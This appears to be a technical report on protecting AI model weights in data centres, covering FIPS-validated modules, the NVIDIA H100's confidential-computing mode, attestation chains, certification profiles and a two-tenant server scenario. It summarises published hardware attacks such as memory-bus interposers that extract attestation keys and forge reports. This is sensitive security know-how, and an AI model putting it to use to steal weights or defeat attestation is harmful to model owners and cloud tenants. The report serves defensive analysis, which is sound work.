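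Companies that keep keys outside the host often use a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that performs cryptographic operations without revealing the keys. Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT’s post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3* reports that the US supplier Thales TCT announced a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation for its Luna T-Series on 29 July 2026. ExecutiveBiz reports that the company builds the validated module, certificate 5450, into a plug-in card and a network device. The higher level makes sense for a device that may hold the keys to all of a company's models.

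Buyers have to check which edition of FIPS 140 a security module was validated under, as well as its level. Fortanix advertised a module validated at Level 3 of the older FIPS 140-2. But Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a vendor's guide, gives 21 September 2026 as the date when FIPS 140-2 certificates move to a historical list, and new government systems are not supposed to rely on modules from that list. Fortanix had an appliance under FIPS 140-3 review in July 2026, and in November another entry for the appliance appeared among the modules in laboratory testing.

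### The validation of NVIDIA's H100 GPU

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has a FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 2, under certificate 5446. Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA through the process, announced the validation in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* but gave no date for it. The H100 probably passed in late July or early August 2026. NIST's programme was still resolving comments on it on 25 July, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), a copy of the official list of modules in process, and atsec dates certificate 5445 to 28 July and certificate 5461 to 5 August. Certificate numbers are only a rough guide to dates, because a list from NIST (2026) dates certificate 5165 two weeks later than certificate 5169.

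Corsec also doesn't specify the module's boundary, services or firmware versions, all of which a buyer needs to know, and refers readers to NIST's website for the security policy. The module has the same name as the whole GPU, but its boundary may enclose only the security processors that handle keys and not the GPU's memory. In that case, the Level 2 protection against tampering doesn't cover the memory, where the weights are held most of the time. The validation supports the encryption in NVIDIA's Secure AI configuration only if the services in the security policy include the functions that this encryption uses.

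NIST (2025) allows a product to be labelled as compliant only while it uses the validated version of the module, so a firmware upgrade could end compliance. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* mentions several firmware releases for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and notes that an operator using Secure AI with release 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. If NIST validated one of the earlier releases, an operator who has upgraded can't restore compliance by downgrading.

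For the validated version, the certificate is good evidence that the GPU implements approved algorithms correctly and protects its keys to Level 2. This matters because an error in the encryption could expose the weights as they cross the PCIe link. Corsec says that validation provides a high degree of "product security, assurance, and dependability", but NIST states that it gives no warranty and that nobody has performed a reliability test.

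The validation does not show that two tenants on one H100 are isolated from each other. That isolation depends on how the GPU divides and clears its memory, which is not a cryptographic function. A leak like LeftoverLocals could happen even if every algorithm and self-test worked correctly, because the GPU computes on decrypted data. Corsec's announcement could mislead readers about this because its description of the product says that MIG, NVIDIA's hardware partitioning, helps the H100 "securely accelerate workloads", which the validation did not establish.

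Validated encryption does not protect data that the system sends unencrypted. In a protected mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA leaves NVLink, the direct connection between the GPUs, unencrypted to improve performance. Weights or intermediate results that cross those links depend on other protections.

The H100's certificate doesn't cover newer products such as the GPUs in the DGX B300. NIST (2026) listed no NVIDIA module in laboratory testing on 28 November 2026. However, it withheld one of the list's 226 entries, and modules leave the list when the laboratory submits its report. One newer NVIDIA module had reached the next stage, but it is for Vera, NVIDIA's server CPU, so its validation would not cover a GPU. According to sec-certs' *NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module* (2026), the module joined the list of modules in process on 21 August, entered review on 16 September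 and was still in review on 6 November.

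## Accelerators, confidential computing and attestation

On an ordinary host, anyone with root access can copy the weights once the loading program has decrypted them. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. The processor maintains a protected area, the trusted execution environment (TEE), which the host's kernel and hypervisor can't read. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the hardware also disables debugging features inside the TEE and can produce signed reports that identify the code running there, which are used in attestation.

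### Who the owner of the weights still has to trust

NVIDIA's protected GPUs work only with confidential virtual machines, in which the TEE is a whole guest. Intel supports such guests with TDX, and AMD with SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts each guest's memory with a separate key that the hypervisor never receives, so a bribed administrator who checkpoints the guest would get only encrypted memory.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines how NVIDIA extends this protection to the H100 GPU. The design has to withstand an attacker who controls the host's firmware, kernel, hypervisor and baseboard management controller, and who can read or alter traffic between the CPU and GPU. The table compares who could read the weights with and without this protection.

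| Party or component | Ordinary guest | Confidential guest with a protected GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel, hypervisor and their administrators | Can read the weights | Can stop the guest, but should not be able to read the weights |
| Host firmware and management controller | Can usually get to the weights | Should not be able to read the weights |
| Guest kernel, GPU driver and serving program | Can read the weights | Can read the weights |
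| CPU and GPU manufacturers | The owner relies on their hardware and firmware | The owner also relies on their signing keys |

The third row is the same in both cases, so an attacker who takes over the serving program can still send the weights out. Anyone with root access inside the guest can do the same, so the owner has to remove that access or restrict it tightly.

### From starting the guest to loading the weights

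On an H100, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The host starts the confidential guest. The CPU encrypts the guest's memory and records hashes (cryptographic fingerprints) of the firmware and software that the guest loads.
2. The GPU restarts in protected mode. Its internal processors start in a fixed order and run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU reserves a protected region of its memory, and a firewall blocks the host from it.
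3. The driver in the guest opens an authenticated session with the GPU, using a standard protocol called SPDM. The two sides agree on a secret and derive 44 keys from it, 32 of which protect bulk copying.
4. The guest requests an attestation report from the GPU and checks it. If the report is acceptable, the guest can switch the GPU to its ready state.
5. The guest sends an attestation report about itself to the key-management service, which releases the key for the weights.
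6. The guest decrypts the weights in its own memory, encrypts them again with a session key, and puts them in a staging buffer that the host can read. The GPU fetches them over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into its protected region.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe step 5 in more detail. The guest creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report. The service verifies the report and encrypts the weight key with that public key, so only this guest can decrypt it. However, anyone who takes over the company's cloud administration account may be able to edit the service's policy and give themselves the weight key without breaking any TEE.

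After step 6, the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory because, as Gu and colleagues point out, a GPU needs unencrypted data in its memory to compute. The firewall protects this data from the host's software, and the chip's dense packaging makes it hard to probe physically. Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that confidential computing on the newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypts NVLink, which NVIDIA leaves unencrypted in its protected mode for eight H100s. But the paper seems to be wrong in stating that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory too.

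This design needs two TEEs because the CPU handles unencrypted weights before the GPU does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design with one TEE, in which the key service sends the weight key directly to the accelerator and the CPU only passes encrypted data along. An attacker who broke the CPU's protection would not get the unencrypted weights.

### Certification and attestation

A security certificate for a kernel applies to every copy of the evaluated version, but it does not show which version a particular server is running. Attestation can identify the version on that server, but it does not establish whether that version is secure.

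To connect an attestation to a certificate, the verifier needs reference values, the hashes that the approved versions should produce. Suppose a company wants proof that a guest is running SUSE's certified kernel. BSI publishes checksums for the installation images, but the CPU measures what the guest loads at startup, after the customer has installed the required updates. Someone the company trusts would therefore have to set up the certified configuration, record its measurements and sign them. Even then, a match would not show that the certificate's assumptions hold, for example that the administrators are honest.

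NVIDIA publishes signed lists of reference values for its GPUs. The verifier in the guest first checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the individual GPU to NVIDIA, using its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in case the driver supplies a false one. It checks with NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked, then compares the 64 measurement records in the GPU's attestation report with the list. A match shows that NVIDIA approved the firmware, but not that a laboratory examined it. The report also identifies the firmware version, which an operator can compare with the version in the H100's FIPS 140-3 validation.

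The model's owner needs to know what the program that decrypts the weights does, as well as its hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. The owner and the cloud provider can then each audit the source, build the program separately and compare hashes. Without these checks, an attacker who controls the build machine could add code that leaks the weights, and the attestation report would correctly identify the altered program.

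Attestation measurements mostly cover what a machine loaded at startup, so they don't change when an attacker takes over a running program. Standard reports also describe only the virtual machine's image as a whole, so they may not identify the model. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a research system that adds hashes of models and their adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) to the attested identity.

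### The examination of the H100

NVIDIA publishes no full specification of its protected mode, and much of the software is closed. Gu and colleagues modified the open parts of the driver to record its communication with the GPU, observed the closed parts indirectly through altered libraries, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They used a server with AMD processors and assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine.

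Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading every address in the 16-megabyte range through which a host controls the GPU. With protected mode off, 7.94 percent of about 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 1,042 reads (0.02 percent) did. The firewall hides most of the GPU's controls, but NVIDIA hasn't fully documented what the remaining ones do, and the researchers asked the company to explain why the host needs them.

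The researchers then identified six paths that carry data between the guest and the GPU. On the path for management commands, the driver encrypts the contents but leaves information about the queue readable. A malicious host can track which commands are active and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. On another path, the time a transfer takes can reveal its size. The host can also interfere with the signals reporting that the GPU has finished erasing memory, so software might treat memory as clean too early.

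None of these leaks exposed the weights. But weights travel on the path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, and this was the only path whose protection the researchers could not confirm. CUDA's main components are closed-source, so the researchers could only infer that data on this path is encrypted the same way as on the others.

Asad and Grunseid's benchmark provides some of the missing evidence, although it was not a security study. They copied 8.25 GiB from a Blackwell GPU to the guest and counted 8.44 GiB passing through the guest's decryption library. This is good evidence that bulk copies in that direction are encrypted. It doesn't show that NVIDIA manages the keys correctly, and the H100 may behave differently.

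### Attestation on Google Cloud

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes a test of the complete attestation process. The security company had early access to Google Cloud machines that combined Intel TDX with an H100. It generated reports from the CPU and the GPU, checked them with the manufacturers' services and its own tools, and tried to reproduce the measurements.

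CENSUS built its own Ubuntu image and predicted some of the measurements that the CPU later reported. It also rebuilt the Intel program that signs TDX reports and got the same hash as Intel. It could not do the same for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates confidential guests from the hypervisor, because Intel offered no way to reproduce the build. Google provided a tool to check the guest's startup firmware but did not provide the firmware's source code. A customer can therefore confirm that the TDX module and the firmware are the ones Intel and Google intended, but can't trace either to source code that an outsider has audited.

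CENSUS also found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key. Intel could use it to sign a false report that would pass every signature check. CENSUS considered this unlikely, but the owner of a valuable model has to consider whether a government could compel Intel to do it or an attacker could steal the key from Intel.

The GPU's report covers its firmware but doesn't establish that the driver in the guest is genuine. The driver sets up the encrypted session, so a malicious one could undermine the protection while the GPU's report looked normal. The CPU's measurements therefore have to cover the driver, which requires the guest to check its whole file system, for instance with Linux's dm-verity.

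A service that was supposed to attest the CPU and GPU together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked the two reports itself. The CPU's report included a hash of the server's certificate for encrypted connections, and the client accepted the GPU's result only over a connection that used this certificate. The link is unreliable if an attacker can forge the CPU's report, because the GPU's result may then come from a GPU in another computer.

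CENSUS found a bug in Intel's online verification service and advised customers to compare the service's result with the original report. A GPU driver newer than the one in NVIDIA's deployment guide crashed the guest's kernel. Operators may therefore have to delay a driver security update until NVIDIA supports that version in protected mode.

### The performance cost on Blackwell

Operators are unlikely to use confidential computing if it makes their GPUs much slower. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran the same models on it with confidential computing on and off.

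| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, with modified software | Under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Serving on one GPU, with unmodified software and unsuitable settings | About 35–39% |

The slowdown from protection comes mainly from communication, while calculations are barely affected. Sending one piece of work to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because protected commands pass through an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test, a program that sent 181 separate pieces of work for each step of text generation ran 2.41 times slower with protection. When the program recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as one unit, protection slowed it by only 4 percent.

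Encrypting the links between GPUs adds overhead that is harder to remove in software. This overhead explains the higher figure for training, in which GPUs constantly exchange results. Loading weights is also slower, because one CPU core per GPU does the encryption, at about 10 gigabytes per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights spread evenly over eight GPUs takes at least 12.5 seconds to load, which is tolerable for a server that then runs for days.

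These results come from one machine, and the company's name suggests a commercial interest in low figures, but NVIDIA has reported similar ones. Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure. They note that protected mode restricts detailed performance measurement because such measurement could leak data, and they turned on the GPU's debug mode for some of their traces. A key service should refuse to release weights to a machine in debug mode.

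### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. All three exploit weaknesses in how server processors encrypt memory.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the encrypted data. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also redirects memory accesses, which lets the attacker read and write memory protected by Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects single programs. Its device costs about $50, and the attack also works against AMD's SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News (2025). Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, which newer machines don't use.

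In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup. They attacked an Intel machine that had every security update and that Intel's service rated as fully trusted, and extracted a key that certifies attestation reports. They also recovered signing keys from a confidential guest on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a new feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

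The underlying weakness is the processors' deterministic encryption. The same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can recognise repeated values without knowing the key. Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers used a stronger method, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version protects up to a terabyte.

With the extracted key, the researchers could forge a report for any machine. They also ran GPU workloads without protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. If a key service releases weights to any server with a valid Intel report, a thief who has extracted the attestation key from a single Intel processor, perhaps bought second-hand, could forge a report for an ordinary server and receive the weights there. Guarding the company's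 data centre would not prevent this, because the thief would not need to enter it.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers approve individual processors known to be in secure buildings and release secrets only to those. This would stop the thief in the example if the service checks the certified processor's identity as well as the signature. It would also make the key service depend on physical security, much as the virtualization profile does through its assumption A.PHYSICAL.

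### The manufacturers' position on physical attacks

Intel and AMD replied that such attacks were outside the scope of their products' protection. For WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel pointed to a 2021 paper in which it had stated this limit, and it did not plan to assign either attack a CVE number. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position for newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gave the same answer to an earlier report from some of the Battering RAM researchers and others.

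The Battering RAM researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates cannot fix the flaw they used, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. Some newer Xeon processors have an optional mode that detects altered memory. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but it seems unlikely to stop attacks that only observe memory, such as TEE.fail.

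Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is the threat these technologies are supposed to counter. This is a fair criticism when a company rents servers from someone it doesn't trust, because the operator has physical access. It is weaker when a company uses confidential computing in its own guarded building to stop administrators who work remotely. But RAND's recommendation for SL4 calls for TEEs with protection against physical attack. According to the manufacturers, SEV-SNP doesn't provide this protection and Intel's memory encryption provides very little, so it has to come from the building's physical security.

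AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access. AMD again classed it as out of scope but still released fixes in December 2025, along with a status bit that identifies patched systems. A verifier can require this bit during attestation and reject machines without the fixes.

Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, a 2026 attack on SEV-SNP that exploits how AMD's processors set up their internal connections at startup. It gives a malicious host full access to a confidential guest's memory and lets it forge attestation reports, and it worked every time in the researchers' tests. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against a malicious host, so the attack falls within its threat model.

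AMD's *TDXRay* describes research on a less direct software attack, which traces which parts of memory a confidential guest on an Intel processor uses, without reading their contents. AMD regards such tracing as out of scope for its own products. A model's weights are read in much the same order whatever their values, so the method seems more likely to expose a user's prompt or a cryptographic key than the weights themselves, though that key could be the one that decrypts the weights.

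### Blackwell's dependence on the CPU

TEE.fail could defeat NVIDIA's attestation without breaking the GPU, because the GPU relies on the confidential guest on the CPU. The preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) identifies this reliance as a gap between Blackwell and what SL5 would require. It reports that Blackwell's memory isolation and its checks on which code may run both depend on a TEE in the CPU, and that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks.

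The finding is consistent with Gu and colleagues' tests, in which the H100's firewall kept the host out of the GPU's memory. The software in the confidential guest has full authority to configure the GPU and handles the weights before the GPU receives them, so an attacker who takes over the guest doesn't have to get past the firewall.

In the draft, an accelerator that holds the most sensitive weights would be a separate security domain. It would store its keys where the host can't read them and control which memory the host may access. It would revoke the host's access before decrypting incoming data and restore it after encrypting the results. A compromised CPU could then stop the work or send bad data, but should not be able to read the weights.

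Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, as evidence that this is possible. Ascend-CC does not trust the CPU. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware attests the sequence of tasks it runs. Checking the sequence matters because an attacker might combine several permitted operations to get data out. For instance, one approved program could copy weights into an output buffer, and another could send the buffer's contents to the host.

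NVIDIA's customers can't add these functions themselves, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware features take years to develop. They suggest instead running only large, combined GPU programs that someone has verified cannot leak data, individually or together. An AI company could do this without the manufacturer's help, but its engineers change their GPU programs often and would have to verify each new version. Neither approach would protect against physical attacks on the accelerator. For those, the draft calls for tamper protection around the processor and its memory.

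### What changes with Vera Rubin

Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's newest generation, Vera Rubin, is in production. Its main system, the NVL72, is a rack with 72 GPUs. NVIDIA describes it as the first rack-scale TEE, and StorageReview reports that it encrypts traffic on every bus. A model too large for eight GPUs could therefore run on many more without its weights or intermediate results crossing an unencrypted link inside the rack.

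The rack also uses NVIDIA's Vera CPU instead of one from Intel or AMD. An NVIDIA representative quoted in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* said that the CPU's confidential computing feature allows protection across the rack. Owners must therefore still trust the CPU, a dependence that Thiergart and colleagues criticised in Blackwell. They would no longer have to trust Intel's or AMD's attestation keys, but a theft of NVIDIA's keys could undermine the reports from both the CPU and the GPUs.

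The memory-bus attacks of 2025 targeted Intel and AMD processors, and Vera uses a different type of memory, LPDDR5X, so they don't show how well Vera would resist similar attacks. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises hardware-based attestation for the new platform, as for Hopper and Blackwell. Outside researchers would need to repeat the work of Gu and colleagues and of Chuang and colleagues on a Vera Rubin rack to find out how well the platform resists attack.

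## Combining certificates for one eight-GPU server

The SUSE and NVIDIA hypervisor certificates depend on hardware and firmware that the laboratories did not evaluate. A server's manufacturer can apply for a separate certificate covering these layers. Even combined with a hypervisor certificate, it would leave gaps on an AI host, mainly around the GPUs and the administrators.

### What the platform profile covers

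The US requirements for such a certificate are in NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), which applies to servers, desktop computers, laptops and tablets. Version 2.0 is dated 16 April, and the sec-certs index of certification data lists it as active from 22 April.

The certified product is the hardware and firmware needed to run what NIAP calls tenant software, usually an operating system or a hypervisor, but not the tenant software itself. On a server, the product explicitly includes any management controller that updates the firmware. An attacker who controls that device can replace the firmware remotely.

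The profile lists GPUs among typical platform components, along with processors, network cards and power supplies. But the boundary includes only what is necessary for hosting tenant software, and a hypervisor can start without the eight GPUs, so a manufacturer could argue for leaving them out. A buyer has to check the security target to see whether the GPUs are included.

The manufacturer may also leave out full-drive encryption and the dedicated security component if they have their own certificates. A dedicated security component is a chip or similar part that stores keys and performs sensitive operations. DSC-iTC, a group of companies, laboratories and certification bodies, sets the requirements for such parts in its *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025).

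### Firmware integrity, updates and recovery

The platform profile has eleven mandatory requirements. Four of them control which firmware the server runs:

- FPT_ROT_EXT.1 establishes a root of trust, the starting point for all later checks. It can be code or a key in memory that nobody can rewrite, a management controller with its own root, or a record of correct measurements in a security chip or on another machine.
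- FPT_ROT_EXT.2 requires the server to verify all other changeable firmware, usually by hash or digital signature, before relying on it.
- FPT_PPF_EXT.1 allows changes to firmware only through the update mechanism.
- FPT_TUD_EXT.1 gives the manufacturer a choice of update mechanisms. The server may check an update before installing it, or install it and check it before running it. It may also require someone to be physically present, or have no update mechanism at all.

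The last option is puzzling, because NIAP also limits the profile to platforms that support firmware updates.

Evaluators try to overwrite the firmware in at least three places, including the first code that runs and the update mechanism itself. They also alter the firmware and restart the server to see whether it responds as the manufacturer described. If altering the firmware would take too much time or money, the certification body may accept the manufacturer's own test results. The root of trust has no prescribed test.

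When a check fails, the server may stop, shut down or start a recovery process. It may also notify someone, skip the code that failed and carry on. The recovery requirement, FPT_RVR_EXT.1, applies only if the manufacturer chooses recovery as a response. A certified server with damaged firmware may therefore just fail to start, which protects the weights but interrupts the service. Skipping the failed code is riskier, because that code might have set up a protection the hypervisor relies on.

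If the GPUs are inside the boundary, these rules apply to their firmware too. NIAP tells manufacturers to state any separate root of trust for firmware on an add-in card. A pass would then be evidence that the GPU runs only firmware with a valid signature or hash, but not that this firmware erases memory correctly or keeps two tenants apart.

Two other mandatory requirements, FMT_LIM.1 and FMT_LIM.2, cover test and debug functions left over from manufacturing. The evaluator runs every documented command for reading data and checks that the output contains no user data or firmware code. This would be one of the profile's most useful tests for a GPU, since a working debug port could expose the weights in the GPU's memory.

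Firmware protection does not cover the firmware's settings. The hypervisor needs the IOMMU to confine the GPUs, but an administrator can switch the IOMMU off in those settings without modifying the firmware. None of the eleven requirements covers whether the IOMMU works or whether the processor keeps different programs' memory separate. A requirement for trusted execution environments, FDP_TEE_EXT.1, exists but is not mandatory.

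### The two use cases for servers

The first use case is a server in a physically secure data centre. This use case adds ten requirements to the mandatory ones, five on audit logs and five on how administrators log in. The server needs no extra physical protection, because the profile assumes that the data centre provides it.

The second is for servers in less secure places, or for owners whose policies require more. It includes the same ten requirements and adds two from the Common Criteria catalogue: FPT_PHP.2, which requires the product to notify someone of physical tampering, and FPT_PHP.3, which requires it to resist tampering. The catalogue lets the manufacturer specify which kinds of tampering the product resists. A buyer worried about the memory-bus attacks of 2025 should therefore check that the security target lists interposers. A case that resists opening might satisfy the wording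 without stopping an attack through a board that someone installed in the memory slot before delivery.

### What the platform profile assumes

A platform certificate has nine assumptions of its own. The most important for an AI host are:

- The roots of trust contain nothing malicious. NIAP makes this an assumption because nobody can verify their integrity.
- Nobody compromised the hardware before or during assembly, or tampered with the server on its way to the customer.
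- The people who develop and build the product are not hostile.
- The manufacturer's main signing key is safe.
- The manufacturer supplies timely updates for known flaws, and the administrators install them.
- The administrators are trustworthy. The profile does not expect the server to withstand a malicious one.

The profile's table of objectives gives little help with some of these. It links the safety of the manufacturer's signing key and the security of the supply chain to an objective that the customer's administrator is careful and honest, but an administrator in a data centre cannot protect a key at the manufacturer's headquarters.

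"Administrator" here means someone who manages the hardware, for example through the management controller. A hypervisor administrator counts as an ordinary user of the platform. The profile treats attacks on the firmware by tenant software as a threat, so a certified server should resist a hypervisor administrator who tries to plant malicious code in the firmware. On an ordinary host, however, that administrator can read the weights without changing the firmware.

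Direct attacks by one tenant on another are out of scope. On a server with a hypervisor, the hypervisor is the platform's tenant, so two customers in separate virtual machines are part of the same tenant. Leaving their separation to the hypervisor makes sense for main memory, but NIAP's virtualization profile has no specific rules for a GPU's own memory.

The platform profile comes closer with another threat, in which a tenant learns about other tenants from physical effects of the server's operation, possibly including timing or power use. Data left in a GPU's memory doesn't fit that description well, so it's possible that neither profile covers a flaw like LeftoverLocals.

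### Whether any AI server has a platform certificate

The available lists show no sign of a product certified against the protection profile for general-purpose computing platforms. NSA's *CSfC Components List* names the commercial products that the US National Security Agency accepts for protecting classified data, and its category for general-purpose computing platforms was empty in early September 2026. The sec-certs index shows no references to version 2.0 of the profile, and sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Computing Platform, Version 1.0* shows none to the first version, from February 2022.

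This evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because a server maker might have a certificate and never have applied for the NSA list. The NSA lists a product only if it already appears on NIAP's list and the vendor has signed an agreement with the NSA.

### When one certificate supports another

The benefit of a second certificate depends on how its conclusions fit the first one's assumptions. The argument uses these statements:

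- H: the hypervisor meets its requirements.
- P: the platform meets its requirements.
- A: the hypervisor's assumptions about the platform are true.
- B: the hypervisor's other assumptions are true.
- C: the platform's assumptions are true.
- T: the listed threats to the hypervisor are countered.

The hypervisor's certificate supports the argument that H, A and B together imply T. If P and C imply A, then H, P, B and C also imply T. The operator then has to accept C instead of taking A on trust.

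This is an improvement if C is easier to believe than A. The virtualization profile assumes that nobody compromised the platform before the customer installed the hypervisor. The platform profile assumes only that the server was sound on delivery and that its roots of trust are honest. A platform certificate would help if the server ran other software for a year before its owner installed the hypervisor, because an attacker should not have been able to leave altered firmware behind.

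A does not follow from P and C if the hypervisor needs something the platform's laboratory did not examine. The IOMMU is the clearest example on an AI host. A server whose IOMMU has a design flaw can still pass every mandatory platform requirement, although the hypervisor's own tests might reveal the flaw. The assumption that administrators are trusted is in both B and C, so it remains.

### Composed and composite evaluation

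Common Criteria has two formal methods for checking whether certified parts fit together. A composed evaluation starts with components that have each passed separately. The standard would call the server the base component and the hypervisor the dependent component. The evaluation then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The hypervisor's developer lists the services that the hypervisor takes from the server.
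2. The laboratory checks whether the server's evaluation covered those services.
3. The laboratory tests the two components together.
4. It looks for weaknesses that the combination introduces or makes exploitable.

The second step would reveal the gap around the IOMMU. CAP-C, the most demanding package for this method, covers attackers of about the same ability as EAL4 does, so it would provide little evidence of protection against the best-funded attackers in RAND's scale.

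A composite evaluation starts with a certified lower layer and evaluates the upper layer running on it. The method comes from smart cards, where one company makes the chip and another writes the software. The laboratory that evaluated the chip reports its results to the laboratory evaluating the software, which can then use them without repeating the work. The second laboratory checks that the two security targets are compatible, that the software developer used the right version of the chip, and that the software follows the chip maker's instructions. It then tests and attacks the complete card.

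For an AI host, the server maker would have to provide such a report to the laboratory evaluating the hypervisor, and the GPU maker might have to provide one to the laboratory evaluating the server. Smart-card companies are used to this arrangement, but it would be harder for a server that combines firmware from a dozen suppliers.

Neither US profile includes this work. Both leave the Common Criteria class for composition out of their assurance requirements, and NIAP does not allow any other profile to be used in a joint configuration with the platform profile. A customer with both certificates gets two separate results and has to compare the documents without a laboratory's help.

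NSA offers its own customers more help. It publishes reference designs for protecting classified data, and customers fill each role in a design with a product from NSA's list. For hardware drive encryption, some certificates cover only the part that obtains the user's authorisation, and others cover only the part that encrypts the drive. A customer who buys a product certified for one part must pair it with a listed product certified for the other. The certificates fit together because the requirements for the two parts were written as a pair. Nobody has written such a pair for hypervisors and GPUs.

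The agency also checks whether two layers are independent. A manufacturer that supplies both has to document how they differ in hardware, code, cryptographic libraries and development teams, and the code bases must differ significantly. An AI company should check this too for a server that runs SUSE Linux as both host and guest. Both layers use the same kernel code, so a single flaw might let an attacker take over the guest and then the host.

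### Why versions and configurations must match

Suppose one laboratory certifies a server with firmware version 2.1, and another tests the hypervisor on the same server model with version 2.4. If version 2.4 sets up the IOMMU differently, the first result doesn't describe the machine on which the hypervisor passed. Both certificates are valid, but they can't be combined into one argument without further evidence.

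For example, Cisco's ASAv 9.20, a virtual firewall, completed its US evaluation in January 2025 on version 7.0 of VMware's ESXi hypervisor. NSA now advises customers to run it on ESXi 8.0, probably because VMware's general support for 7.0 has ended. ESXi 8.0 has its own entry in the US scheme, but the firewall wasn't evaluated on it, so customers have to request a deviation from the rule that they use the evaluated configuration.

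Manufacturers can avoid some repeat testing by showing that two platforms are equivalent. Under the platform profile's rules, platforms with processors from different vendors are never equivalent. If the processors are equivalent and the firmware is the same version, the functions in that firmware count as equivalent. If the firmware versions differ, the manufacturer must show that each security function follows the same path through the code. The security target must identify each processor by model number and microarchitecture version. NIAP does not require comparable detail for GPUs.

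The settings have to agree as well. The platform profile allows administrators to manage a server remotely through its management controller, but SUSE's configuration requires a direct connection for the system console. An operator who notices the conflict can probably follow both by using the controller for firmware updates and never for the console.

The certificates may also come from different editions of the standard. SUSE's evaluation used version 3.1 of Common Criteria, while the platform profile uses the 2022 edition. BSI recommends regularly reassessing results that feed into a larger system, for example once a year, because attack methods improve.

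### A server with two tenants

Suppose a cloud company owns an eight-GPU inference server and rents half of it to each of two tenants. Tenant A is an AI developer serving a model whose weights it does not publish. Tenant B is a stranger with full control of its own virtual machine. The hypervisor passes four GPUs through to each tenant's virtual machine, which has its own GPU driver, container runtime and serving program. The aim is to keep A's weights from B and from the cloud company's staff.

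The best case for certification would be a host that runs SUSE's certified configuration on a processor from the evaluation, in a server that has a platform certificate for the first use case with the GPUs inside the boundary. An operator could not buy this combination with a DGX B300, because its processors are too new for SUSE's certificate. The ledger shows the gaps that would remain even in this best case.

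| What A depends on | Certificate or control that could supply it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sound hardware and firmware on delivery | Vetted suppliers, attestation, inspection on arrival | Malicious hardware or a dishonest root of trust |
| No altered firmware after delivery | Platform certificate | Flaws in correctly signed firmware |
| A working IOMMU and memory separation | Tests in SUSE's evaluation | Design flaws, and behaviour with GPUs |
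| Separation of the guests' main memory | SUSE's certificate | Unknown flaws in the kernel or QEMU |
| A safe GPU driver | Passthrough, prompt updates | A flaw in A's driver can expose A's weights |
| Tenant separation inside the GPU | Whole GPUs for each tenant, clearing before reassignment | No certificate confirms the clearing |
| Separation on the links between GPUs | Correct switch settings, link encryption where available | No certificate covers the switches' separation of tenants |
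| A safe container runtime | Running it inside the guest | An escape exposes everything in A's guest |
| Honest hardware administrators | Split roles, logs on another machine | Staff who conspire |
| Honest hypervisor administrators | Confidential computing | Physical attacks, stolen attestation keys |
| Honest administrators inside A's guest | No routine root access, approval by two people | Whoever can change the guest's image |
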